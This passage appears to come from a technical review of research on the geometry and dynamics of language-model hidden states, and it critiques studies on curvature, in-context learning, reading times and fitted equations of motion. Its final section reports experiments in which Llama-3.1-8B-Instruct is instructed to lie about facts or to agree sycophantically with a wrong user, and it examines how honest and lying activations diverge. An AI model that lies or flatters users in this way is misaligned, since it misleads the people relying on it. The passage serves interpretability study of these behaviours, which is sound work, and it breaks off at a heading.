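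Finally, they compared curvature with surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the word's probability, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Sentences with higher average surprisal were more curved in the middle layers, but the correlation never exceeded about 0.2.

### Slow change as an alternative explanation

When a path turns by 110 degrees at every token, extending it in a straight line predicts the next state poorly. If two successive steps have the same length, taken as 1, predicting the second by repeating the first gives an error of 2 sin(c/2), where c is the angle between them. Predicting no movement gives an error of 1.

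| Angle between steps | Error from repeating the last step | Error from predicting no movement | Best multiple of the last step to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 1.73 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 110° | 1.64 | 1 | −0.34 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Repeating the last step helps predict the next one only when the angle between them is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, the best prediction based on the last step is to go back a third of the way along it. The straightening in GPT-2 XL therefore does not make simple extrapolation work in the full activation space. A straighter path could still exist in a few dimensions, hidden by large token-specific variation in the others, but an average over all dimensions cannot show this.

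Hosseini and Fedorenko themselves raise another explanation. Slowly changing information, such as the topic, helps predict words, and a model that carries it from token to token will have similar neighbouring states. This similarity is enough to reduce curvature. In the random process with a pull towards the origin, 110 degrees corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between neighbouring states, yet continuing in the direction of the last step never helps predict the next state. The next state becomes easier to predict only because it is closer to the current one.

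*Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this relationship to the brain. Brain scans are too noisy for measuring angles directly, so the researchers estimated how strongly activity at one moment depends on activity at the moment before. In two people listening to a ten-minute story, this dependence was weakest in the auditory cortex and tended to increase in regions that process language at a higher level. Xu and colleagues conclude that the paths become straighter. But they measured slowness, so their data cannot show whether the paths become straighter or activity just changes more slowly.

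To test whether slow change explains straightening, Hosseini and Fedorenko proposed training models on artificial sequences in which the next item depends on either a short or a long stretch of context. If straightening appeared only with the long stretches, slow change would be the better explanation.

### Random walks on a grid of words

Language models can learn a task from their prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Hosseini and colleagues asked whether token trajectories straighten as this happens. They used the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which Google trained only to predict text. They focused on layers 15 to 25 because straightening peaked there in 600 natural passages.

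For the main experiment, the researchers placed 36 common words at random on a 6 × 6 grid. A random walk moved from one word to a neighbouring one at each step, and the model received only the resulting list of words. The list ended with a test walk of five words. No four-word stretch of the test walk had appeared before, so the model could not simply copy it. The researchers compared test walks within the first 64 tokens with test walks near the end of a context of up to 1,024 tokens.

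After a long context, Gemma had learned which words were neighbours on the grid. Its logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) rose for words next to the current one and fell for the others. The trajectories of the test walks were also straighter than after a short context, with an effect size (d) of 0.75 standard deviations. Showing the exact test walk once near the start of the context did not change the straightening, which suggests that the effect does not depend on copying.

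Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the neighbours' logits and 0.87 with the difference between neighbours and non-neighbours. But any two quantities that rise steadily with context will be highly correlated, and each correlation is based on only five averages, which leaves 0.87 just short of the usual threshold for significance. A better test would be whether, at a fixed context length, the model predicts individual walks better when their trajectories are straighter.

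Extrapolation is also an implausible way to solve this task. From a word in the middle of the grid, a random walk is equally likely to go straight on, turn left, turn right or go back, so a good predictor should favour all four neighbours equally rather than the one that extends the line. The four moves turn the path by 0, 90, 90 and 180 degrees, an average of 90, so even a model with a perfect internal map of the grid would produce a path with a curvature of about 90 degrees. The straightening more likely means that Gemma comes to represent neighbouring words as more similar, which shortens the steps between them.

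The other measurements fit this reading too. After a long context, the trajectories occupied fewer dimensions (d = 1.37 for the participation ratio), and the first principal component dominated the second more strongly (d = 0.93). Both changes can occur simply because neighbouring states become more alike, though Hosseini and colleagues treat them as further signs of a smoother path that could help prediction. For seven states, the participation ratio is about 6 if the states are independent and 2.3 if they follow a random walk.

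In a harder version, the walk took place on a hidden 4 × 4 grid. Each of the 16 positions had four related words, such as kinds of weather or food, and the model received one of the four at random. Trajectories again became straighter with context (d = 1.16). The researchers then left some pairs of words from neighbouring positions out of the context and tested the model on those pairs. Gemma still favoured the correct words, and its trajectories were straighter than after a short context (d = 0.6). It must therefore have learned something about the groups of words, not only which word followed which. The related meanings would have made the groups easier to find.

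### Few-shot tasks and riddles

A few-shot prompt gives a model several solved examples and then a new question. In one task, each example has three parts: a question such as "Q: Latvia", a line break with "A:", and the answer "Riga". Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma eight examples before the test question and measured curvature separately in each part, using only the prompts that Gemma answered correctly.

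| Part of the prompt | Capital cities, as examples accumulate | Riddles, eighth example against first |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Less straight after the first example, then stable | No significant change |
| Fixed format or list of choices | Steadily straighter | Straighter (d = 1.8) |
| Answer | No significant change | Less straight (d = 1.0) |

The trajectory became straighter through the formatting, which is the same in every example and contains none of the task's content, but not through the answers, where the model has to apply what it has learned. Other tasks, such as counting the colours in a list of animals or choosing the last of five items, gave a broadly similar pattern, although the last-item task showed some reversals in the first few examples. In the riddles, which had multiple-choice answers, the trajectory through the answer became significantly more curved.

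Hosseini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not a single process. They compare the model to a Swiss Army knife with a different tool for each kind of task. Their data show that straightening is not a general sign of in-context learning. Researchers who measured only the grid might have used straightening to detect learning in any prompt, and in the capital-city task that detector would have responded to line breaks.

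The data are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. One mechanism could produce different curvatures when the inputs differ, and a format that repeats word for word is very different from a list of new countries. The answers are also short. Measuring one angle takes three states, so the angles for a one-word answer also depend on the formatting before it, and a lack of change across so few tokens is hard to interpret. To show that the grid and capital-city tasks depend on different mechanisms, researchers would need to disable one ability and find the other intact. Hosseini and colleagues did not do this, and they tested only Gemma 2 models.

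### Curvature and the model's uncertainty

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, moved from whole sequences to single tokens. They asked whether a sharper bend in the last few tokens goes with more uncertainty about the next one. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability that the model gives to token i. The entropy is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. Unlike surprisal, entropy does not depend on which token comes next.

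In both GPT-2 XL and the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B, curvature in the middle layers correlated positively with entropy. The correlation peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy from token to token. The relationship was consistent, and it was strongest around the layers where the paths were straightest. In Pythia, it emerged at the same time as the straightening, and both changed sharply about 0.7% of the way through training, after about 2 billion tokens. The length of the activations and the distance between them were weaker predictors of entropy in the middle layers, or became useful only later.

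To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues pushed the activation of one token in a middle layer, let the model finish its computation, and recorded the changes in curvature and entropy. Each push was a fifth as long as the step to the next token, and they made 300 pushes per token. They drew the pushes from five sets of directions:

| Source of the pushes | Did entropy rise reliably with curvature? |
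|---|---|
| The whole space | No |
| A random plane | No |
| The main directions of variation in all activations | No |
| The main directions of this text's own steps | Yes |
| The plane of the last two steps | Yes, most strongly |

They conclude that entropy depends on curvature only along the path the model is following, and that the model is robust to changes in curvature elsewhere. When a push within the plane bent the path more, entropy tended to rise even though the text stayed the same, so the correlation across ordinary text isn't due solely to difficult passages happening to have curved paths.

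The negative results are weaker evidence than they appear. For a small push, the change in entropy depends on how far the push goes along one direction, and the change in curvature on how far it goes along another. The correlation between the two changes is then the cosine of the angle between these directions, once both are projected onto the subspace from which the pushes are drawn. Suppose that entropy were equally sensitive to all of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, and that moving along one of them bent the path. The correlation would be 1/√1,600 = 0.025 in the whole space and 1/√2 = 0.71 in the plane of the last two steps, although bending the path would have the same effect on entropy in both. The direction that bends the path also lies within that plane, so pushes from a random plane hardly move along it. King and colleagues matched the sizes of the curvature changes across the five sets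 of pushes, but this does not remove the difference.

For a given step length, bending the path more sharply also brings the current state closer to the state two tokens earlier. Entropy may rise because the push mixes in information from an older token, regardless of its effect on the angle. Pushing the activation towards older tokens outside the plane would be a useful comparison. In Pythia's late layers, pushes within the plane had the opposite effect on entropy, but they also scrambled the ranking of possible next tokens, so King and colleagues draw no conclusion from the reversal.

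The small correlation is compatible with the causal result. The 300 pushes change one thing about one token, while natural tokens differ in many ways, most of which affect entropy without changing the curvature. The experiment makes it likely that movement in this plane is one influence on entropy, and the correlation suggests that it is a minor one. The experiment does not establish how many bits of entropy a given bend adds, because a correlation between changes measures how consistently they occur together, not how large they are.

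In a final experiment, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens, adding a term to the training objective that penalised curvature in layers 7 and 8 in one version and rewarded it in another. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty slightly lowered entropy on three sets of text, and the reward slightly raised it on two of the three. The comparison included only sentences whose curvature changed in the intended direction in both versions, so it may overstate the effect on text in general.

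All versions predicted held-out text about equally well. The straighter models were therefore more confident without being more accurate, which would be an improvement only if the ordinary models had been underconfident. If prediction depended on straight paths, rewarding curvature should have made the predictions worse. The change in curvature may have been too small to have this effect, or the models may have learned to carry the same information in other ways.

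Sentence endings are an exception to the rule that straight paths go with confident predictions. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen) tracks the token trajectories of Qwen3-4B through a set of stories. The paths were straightest at the last word of a sentence, but surprisal peaked on the next word. At the end of a sentence, the model has just completed a familiar structure but cannot easily predict how the next sentence will begin.

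### Trajectories and human reading times

People read unexpected words more slowly, and surprisal is the standard predictor of how much more slowly. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, asked whether the path of a model's activations adds anything to that prediction. Barenholtz fitted a straight line to the activations of the three preceding words, extended it by one word, and measured the distance from there to the actual activation h(t). For three points, the predicted state is

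[4h(t−1) + h(t−2) − 2h(t−3)] / 3

The distance is called trajectory extrapolation error. If readers follow the direction a text is heading, they should slow down at words where this error is large, even when the words are not unlikely.

The main data came from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see each word. Extrapolation error in the middle layer of the smallest GPT-2 was almost unrelated to surprisal (correlation 0.044). Barenholtz divided the words into thirds on each measure. Words high only in surprisal took about 4% longer to read than words low on both measures, and words high only in extrapolation error took about 0.8% longer, a statistically significant difference. Extrapolation error in two Pythia models also improved predictions of reading time.

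Barenholtz also analysed garden-path sentences, which readers first misinterpret and then have to reinterpret, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell". More than 2,000 people had read 24 such items. Extrapolation error improved the prediction of their reading times, while surprisal did not. The improvement varied erratically with the number of preceding words the line was based on. At the middle layer, it was moderate for three words, absent for five and larger for seven. It also shrank when each item was given its own baseline, so a few unusual sentences may account for much of it.

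It is doubtful that the measure captures a direction of travel. Barenholtz compared the fitted line with the actual step to the current word and found an average absolute cosine of 0.44, far above the 0.029 for random directions. One word later it had dropped to 0.10. Barenholtz concludes that the path has a direction that persists for a single word, but an absolute cosine treats a step straight back along the line as a perfect match.

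Random directions are also the wrong baseline, because the line and the step to the current word share an activation, as two successive steps do. Independent activations would therefore give a cosine of −0.5 at the current word and close to 0 one word later. In the random process with a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring states, the absolute values are 0.44 and 0.09, almost exactly the published numbers. For a line through five words, independent activations would give 0.45, and Barenholtz found 0.39. The published values probably arise because the path usually turns back at each word. Repeating the analysis with signed cosines would show whether it does.

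If the path does turn back, extrapolation error needs another interpretation. If the activations were independent, the three preceding words would contribute 70% of its squared value and the current word 30%. Readers often slow down at a word because an earlier word was difficult, and extrapolation error may partly reflect that delay. Barenholtz controlled for the reading time of the previous word, but not for the frequency or surprisal of the earlier words. Word type may also matter, since the words with low surprisal and high extrapolation error included many connectives such as "and", "as" and "that".

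Controlling for the size of the last step gave mixed results. In GPT-2, larger steps predicted faster reading while larger extrapolation errors predicted slower reading, which suggests that the two measure different things. In Pythia, both predicted reading times in the same direction. Barenholtz proposes a more decisive experiment with sentences that match in surprisal but differ in how far they depart from the extrapolated path. Matching the preceding words as well would show whether readers respond to the path itself or only to the words that make it up.

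## Fitting equations of motion to hidden states

Speed and curvature describe a path that a model has already traced. A fitted equation of motion predicts the next state from the current one, so researchers can test it on new paths. They need to compare it with a simple baseline, such as predicting no change, which can look accurate because neighbouring states are often alike.

### Linear and switching rules

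A linear dynamical system moves the state forward with the same matrix at every step:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b + noise

jPCA fits a restricted rule of this kind, and Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted a version with external inputs to prefrontal recordings. Neuroscientists often add a second equation, y(t) = C x(t) + noise, in which the recorded activity y is a noisy readout of a few hidden variables x. They can then estimate a smooth path from a single trial, even though each neuron fires irregularly.

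A switching linear dynamical system has several rules, each with its own A and b, and a hidden variable z(t) that selects which rule applies at each step. A table lists the probability of a transition from one rule to another. The model suits recordings in which the dynamics of the activity change, such as when an animal stops preparing a reach and starts to move. Researchers usually fit it by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the active rule at each step and refitting every rule to the steps assigned to it.

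Suppose that rule 1 is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 4, which draws the state towards 8, and rule 2 is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), which draws it towards 0. The system starts at 0 and switches after three steps:

| Current state | Active rule | Next state | Best single linear rule | Assuming the last rule still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 4.7 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
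| 3.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 3.8 | 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 2 | 0.875 | 3.1 | 0.875 |

A standard score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best single rule scores 0.16. A forecaster who knows both rules and assumes the most recent one still applies makes one large error at the switch and scores 0.43. Someone who sees the next state before deciding which rule was active scores 1. This perfect score measures how well the rules describe the path in hindsight, so it would be misleading as a measure of prediction.

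### LFADS

In *LFADS*, Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016) replaced the matrix with a recurrent neural network. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of neural recordings, describes the parts of LFADS. One network takes the spikes from a trial and estimates the starting state. A second network and a controller estimate the input at each moment. A third network, the generator, computes later states from the starting state and these inputs. Its activity is reduced to a few factors, which determine every neuron's firing rate.

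The inputs account for changes that the generator can't produce on its own. Unrestricted inputs could reproduce almost any recording, whatever rule the generator had learned, so training penalises inputs that don't vary smoothly. The system could also copy the spikes it receives, so later versions corrupt a random subset of the entries and score the reconstruction only on those.

Sussillo and colleagues report that LFADS recovered firing rates and dynamics better than existing methods on synthetic data, where the true values are known. Much of LFADS is designed to handle noisy spikes, which language models don't have, so researchers can fit simpler equations of motion to a language model's activations.

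### Four regimes of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a switching model to the written reasoning of eight language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the last layer's activation at the end of each sentence, which gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions. They discarded transitions of length 10 or less, in normalised units, as jitter. They then modelled the movement in 40 principal components, which captured about half of the variance.

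A single linear rule predicted the next state with an R² of 0.51. Its errors clustered, and standard criteria for choosing the number of clusters suggested four. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore fitted four rules, which they call regimes, and R² rose to 0.68 on held-out trajectories. In a separate held-out comparison, the four rules scored 0.74 and a single rule in the same 40 dimensions scored 0.58. Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain why the four-rule model has two different scores.

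These predictions are probably not forecasts. Each is an average over the four rules, weighted by the probability that each rule is active. The main text defines these probabilities using only the states so far, but says that the researchers obtained them by forward-backward inference, and the appendix calculates them from the whole trajectory, including the state that the model is supposed to predict.

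Hindsight of this kind could produce the improvement even if there were no regimes. Raising R² from 0.51 to 0.68 removes 35% of the variance that the single rule left unexplained. If the single rule's errors were normally distributed, with half of their variance along one direction, someone could remove 32% by splitting the errors by their sign along that direction, after seeing them, and predicting the average of each half. Carson and Reisizadeh could check for this by recalculating R² with probabilities based only on past states.

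The clusters may also have causes unrelated to reasoning. Discarding short steps leaves a gap around zero, which can split one continuous distribution into separate groups. Pooling eight models could also create separate groups, because the size and typical movements of activations may differ between models. A rule fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems scored 0.73 on the same model and task but only 0.48 on Mistral-7B, so the two models' activations do appear to move differently. A hidden variable that only identified the model would therefore improve the fit. The researchers also don't explain how they applied one set of components to both models, whose activations have 8,192 and 4,096 dimensions respectively.

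They report no score for predicting that the state stays the same. The closest version they report repeats the current state and adds a constant for each regime, and it scored 0.35. If predicting no change also scored 0.35, and the correlation between neighbouring states were the same in every direction, that correlation would be about 0.68. Predicting that each state moves a third of the way back to the overall average would then score 0.46. Much of the single rule's success may therefore reflect a general return to the average.

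The score also depends on whether the rule predicts the next state or the step to it. The table captions refer to the next state, but Carson and Reisizadeh write the regression in terms of the step. If successive states were independent, a linear rule would explain none of the variance in the next state but half of the variance in the step, because a step from an extreme state usually leads back towards the average. If the 0.51 refers to steps, independent states would produce almost exactly the same score.

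Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the four regimes as phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops. They did not test this by labelling sentences and comparing the labels with the regimes. The trajectories average only four transitions each, which is little evidence for how long a phase lasts. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses a similar sentence-by-sentence model but defines a regime as a state that persists and influences later activations. This definition is stricter because it excludes clusters that appear in random order.

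Carson and Reisizadeh also applied their method to misinformation. They generated about 3,000 chains of roughly 50 sentences with Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT, some from neutral prompts and some with misleading prompts inserted at set points. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score from its probabilities for "True" and "False". A switching model with three regimes predicted with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma whether the final score would exceed 0.5. A linear rule was 55% and 52% accurate, respectively.

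The linear rule is a weak baseline. Whether a chain contained misleading prompts might predict the final belief well, and so might the latest belief score, but the researchers tested neither. They also don't say how many sentences the switching model had processed before it made its prediction. Their text and table give different values for the linear rule's R² for the next state, about 0.45 in one and 0.33 to 0.35 in the other.

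### Koopman operators

Switching is one way to handle a system that no single linear rule describes. Another is to change what counts as the state. Let F be the rule that gives the next state, and let g be any measurement of the state. The Koopman operator K turns g into a measurement of the same quantity one step later:

(K g)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F is not, because the future value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their future values. But a full description may need infinitely many measurements.

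Sometimes a few are enough. Consider the rule

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.8x₂(t) + x₁(t)²

The x₁² term makes the system nonlinear. If we add x₁² as a third measurement, its value shrinks to a quarter at each step, which is a linear rule, and the equation for x₂ becomes linear too. Starting from x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the three measurements go from (2, 1, 4) to (1, 4.8, 1), and a single 3 × 3 matrix gives this step and every later one.

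Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates such a matrix from pairs of successive states by finding the one that best maps the first state of each pair to the second. The matrix's eigenvectors are called modes. If the only measurements are the original coordinates, DMD is an ordinary linear regression, and the Koopman operator adds a theoretical interpretation but no extra flexibility.

### One operator per topic

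In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) applied DMD to depth trajectories. Their main model was the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, and their inputs were 100 exam questions in each of 57 subjects. They fitted one rank-100 matrix per subject and used it for every layer. This matrix describes the average transition across a subject's questions and all the layers, unlike a layer's Jacobian.

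The average prediction error was 18% of the length of the true next state. The matrix did slightly worse than predicting a vector of zeros at the first layer, and was much less accurate at the last layer than at the middle layers. From layer 3 to layer 33 it explained about 99% of the variance, and Kayal and Dashti conclude that most of the network is nearly linear.

The researchers compared DMD with a no-change baseline, which predicts that a layer leaves the state as it was. On five subjects, the baseline had an average error of 0.245, and DMD reduced this to 0.190. The fitted matrix therefore captures something beyond the similarity of neighbouring states, but the gain is modest. The researchers calculate variance explained as one minus the squared error, which gives 94% for the baseline and 96% for DMD. They do not give the no-change error for the middle layers alone, where the claim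 of near-linearity applies.

A few large coordinates can also inflate this score. Suppose a state has one coordinate equal to 100 and a hundred others equal to 1. A prediction that gets the large one right and sets the others to zero has an error of 10%, so it explains 99% of the variance on this scale while missing almost everything that distinguishes the state. Language-model states often have a few coordinates much larger than the rest. Standardising each coordinate before calculating the error would show whether these large coordinates dominate the score here.

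Kayal and Dashti also report that a nonlinear version of DMD did worse, with errors between 0.64 and 11.83. This is poor evidence that the layers are linear, because the nonlinear fits failed to capture even the similarity between one state and the next. Predicting no change gives an error of only 0.245, and predicting all zeros gives 1. Kayal and Dashti do not report prediction errors on questions left out of the fit.

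They also use the matrices to compute a fingerprint for each subject, the subspace spanned by the 50 modes that contribute most to the trajectories. When they compared subjects by the angles between these subspaces, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. Machine learning was close to econometrics and computer security, which the researchers suggest may reflect a shared quantitative computation. When they split each subject's questions in half and computed a fingerprint from each half, the two matched 97% of the time, against 2% by chance. This tests whether the fingerprint is stable on new questions, but it doesn't test the matrix's predictions.

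The fingerprint may have little to do with dynamics. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare it with a static description, such as the main directions of a subject's activations, and their results suggest that one would do about as well. Using all 100 modes instead of 50 gave the same 72%. With all 100, the fingerprint is the entire space the matrix can reach. Because most layers change the state only slightly, this space should be close to the one spanned by the 100 main directions of the states, which PCA would find without using the order of the layers.

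### Comparing two systems by their rules

Two systems can visit the same states but follow different rules. For example, one point may move around a circle by 10 degrees per step and another by 20, and comparing the shapes of their paths would not reveal the difference. Conversely, two networks may follow the same rule in different units, so that their activations look unrelated.

Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in 2023 to compare the rules. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) uses it on trained networks and gives the distance as

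d(A, B) = min ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

A and B are the matrices fitted to the two systems, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The minimum is over all matrices C that rotate or reflect the state space. The distance is 0.25 for the two circles and zero for two copies of one system with rotated axes.

In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to compare networks trained on visual memory tasks. Some networks received photographs and others received lists of object properties. For each network, they reduced the states to their main principal components and joined each state to several earlier ones, which helps a linear rule predict a nonlinear system. They then fitted a matrix to each network and calculated the distances. When the list-trained networks were given photographs, their dynamics differed from those of the photograph-trained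 networks no more than photograph-trained networks with different random starts differed from each other. The variation between random starts is a useful baseline, because a DSA distance has no obvious meaning on its own.

DSA reveals little about two systems if the matrices fitted to them predict badly. It also allows only rotations and reflections as changes of coordinates. For example, if a point moves round a circle by 90 degrees per step, doubling the scale of one axis leaves the system unchanged, but the distance between the old and new matrices is 1.12, more than four times the distance between the circles with different speeds. Standardising the axes first would avoid this particular problem. *Beyond DSA* (2026) bases the comparison on conjugacy instead. Two systems are conjugate if some reversible change of coordinates, not necessarily a rotation, turns one into the other.

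DSA could in principle compare models with unrelated activations, because it doesn't depend on which directions a system uses. Kayal and Dashti's fingerprints, which do depend on those directions, are used to compare topics within one model.

### Equations without a fit

In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) propose an equation of motion in which each state moves downhill on a "semantic potential" while the context pushes it, but they do not fit the equation or estimate the potential. Instead, they measure the average step length from token to token, how well the states form clusters, and the persistence of loops and gaps in the states' arrangement. Over 1,080 runs, these measures were associated with text quality after the researchers controlled for the model and sampling settings. Many equations are compatible with such associations, so the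 results do not support this one in particular.

Two of the three measures also do not capture movement, because the clusters and loops in a set of states do not depend on their order. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that clustering was significantly better than in a "temporally-permuted" baseline. Shuffling whole states in time cannot change their clusters, so the baseline must have altered something else.

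Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos, in which two nearly identical starting states separate exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

Here d is the distance between the two paths, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system. If λ were 0.1 per token, the distance would double about every seven tokens. Researchers slightly changed the embeddings of a prompt to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and let the model write its answer, always choosing the most probable token.

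In about 90% of pairs, the two runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. When the runs later chose different tokens, the distance jumped. An exponential curve fitted these paths poorly, so the researchers did not obtain a reliable value of λ, but they still interpret the jumps as qualitative evidence of chaos.

The token choice alone could cause a jump. If the two leading tokens have scores of 5.001 and 5.000, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order even if the disturbance has not grown. The two runs then continue from different tokens, so their activations separate. A better test would force both runs to use the same tokens and measure whether the difference between their activations grows.

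Jaca and colleagues also varied how many previous tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the paths never separated, because nothing could carry the disturbance forward. They separated almost at once with very small windows, not at all with intermediate ones, and after a delay with large ones. In the intermediate case, the two runs produced enough identical tokens to fill the window and push the altered prompt out of it. The experiment supports the claim that attention carries the disturbance, but it does not establish exponential growth.

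They also drew recurrence plots, which have time on both axes and a mark wherever the states at two times are close. They set the threshold for closeness so that a fixed share of pairs, such as 3%, was marked. A diagonal line means that one stretch of the path resembles another for several steps. The first layer's plot had mostly isolated marks, while the last layer's had many short diagonals and blocks, which they compare to plots of chaotic systems.

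The first layer is a partial control because its states are still close to the token embeddings, so repeated phrases should already produce diagonals there. The additional diagonals in the last layer therefore probably reflect more than repeated wording. But random processes with correlated neighbouring states also produce short diagonals and blocks, and the researchers judged the plots by eye. They also compared the effective dimension of the states with that of independent random vectors. This is a weak test because even a random walk appears to occupy few dimensions. None of these analyses predicts a later state, so there is no held-out accuracy to assess.

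### An index from research on brain states

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, borrowed two measures that neuroscientists use to distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia. The Hurst exponent describes how fluctuations grow over longer stretches of time. It is 0.5 for unrelated values and higher if rises and falls tend to persist. Metastability measures how much the synchrony between recording channels varies over time.

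They recorded 128 coordinates of GPT-2-medium, from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 of its 24, while it wrote 256 tokens. There were 15 runs in each of five conditions, and the index combined the two measures with equal weight:

| Condition | Hurst exponent | Metastability | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Repeating a word or phrase | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Reasoning prompts, very random sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
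| Reasoning prompts, attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise in the weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

The metastability values match chance. Synchrony at each moment is the length of the average of 128 arrows, one pointing in the direction of each channel's phase. If the phases are random and unrelated, the standard deviation of this length is √((1 − π/4)/128) = 0.041. The channels therefore show no sign of coordination. This is hard to see from the index because Ugail and Howard rescale each measure by its spread across runs, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 make up a large part of the score.

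The Hurst exponents are above chance, but by less than it appears. With windows of only 4 to 32 tokens, unrelated values give an exponent of about 0.56 instead of 0.5. Correlations between neighbouring tokens would raise the estimate further, so the estimate need not reflect long-range structure. Ugail and Howard also scored exponents near 0.7 highest, a value typical of wakeful human brains, without evidence that it is the best value for a transformer.

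Only one of the four comparisons with ordinary reasoning, the one with very random sampling, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The statistics are also inconsistent. The published means and standard errors for reasoning versus repetition imply a t-value of about 7.9, but Ugail and Howard report 2.48.

The two damaged models show most clearly what the index measures. The damage was in blocks 20 to 23, but the recordings came from blocks 1 to 10, which run earlier. Given the same text, the damaged and intact models would therefore have identical activations in the recorded blocks, so any difference in the index must come from the words the models wrote. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the effects are indirect and that they did not match the conditions for how varied or unpredictable the text was. A simple control would calculate the index from the token embeddings alone.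 If it separated the conditions equally well, the index would be measuring a property of the text that can be detected without the model's later computation.

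## Trajectories under lying, sycophantic and harmful prompts

Suppose a model reads the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. Any difference between the two activation trajectories must come from the instruction or from what the model does in response to it. Researchers use versions of this design to study lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and refusal. They hold the question fixed, change the instruction, the request or the preceding conversation, and look for the point where the trajectories diverge. The design has a weakness, because the text also differs between conditions, so the trajectories would diverge somewhere even if the instruction did not change the model's behaviour.

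### Rotation in a model that lies on request

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether simple statements such as "A group of lions is called a pride" were true. One system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) produced honest answers, and 156 differently worded prompts told the model to lie. At each of the 32 layers, the researchers subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and called the difference the factuality direction. They calculated it separately for honest and lying trials, using only the trials in which the model did as instructed, and measured the cosine between the two directions.

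In the early layers the directions were roughly parallel. The cosine began to fall at about layer 9, and by the late layers the directions were nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues call this rotation. They infer that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation of the fact to follow the instruction. They measure the size of the rotation as

r = max( c(i) − c(j) )

Here c(i) is the cosine at layer i in the first half of the network, and c(j) is the cosine at layer j in the second half. The largest possible value is 2, which occurs when the cosine falls from 1 to −1.

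The researchers made three other comparisons. In the sycophancy condition, the system prompt told the model to agree with the user, who always stated the wrong opinion. In the spatial condition, Alice and Bob sat facing each other, and the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from Bob's point of view instead of Alice's. The third comparison, hallucination, was meant as a negative control. It compared statements the model judged correctly in at least 8 of 10 attempts with statements it judged wrongly at least that often. To test each result, the researchers shuffled the true and false (or left and right) labels 10,000 times and recalculated r.

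| Condition | Average r | p-value from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The last two rows do not fit the conclusions of Yang and colleagues. They report that activations rotate under sycophancy as they do under lying, but the p-value of 0.63 means that most of the shuffles gave at least as large a value. They report no such rotation for hallucination, yet its value is well above chance by the same test. They argue that the cosine means less for hallucination because the activations form curves instead of two clean clusters.

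The hallucination control also differs from the lying condition in that it compares different sentences. Honest and lying trials use the same statements, so their directions should start out parallel simply because the words are the same. With different sentences for known and unknown statements, the cosine need not start near 1, and a lower start leaves it less room to fall. The sycophancy condition has a different confound. The user was always wrong, so every true statement came with the opinion that it was false. The measured direction therefore separates the user's two opinions as well as true and false statements.

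### Adding an answer can look like a rotation

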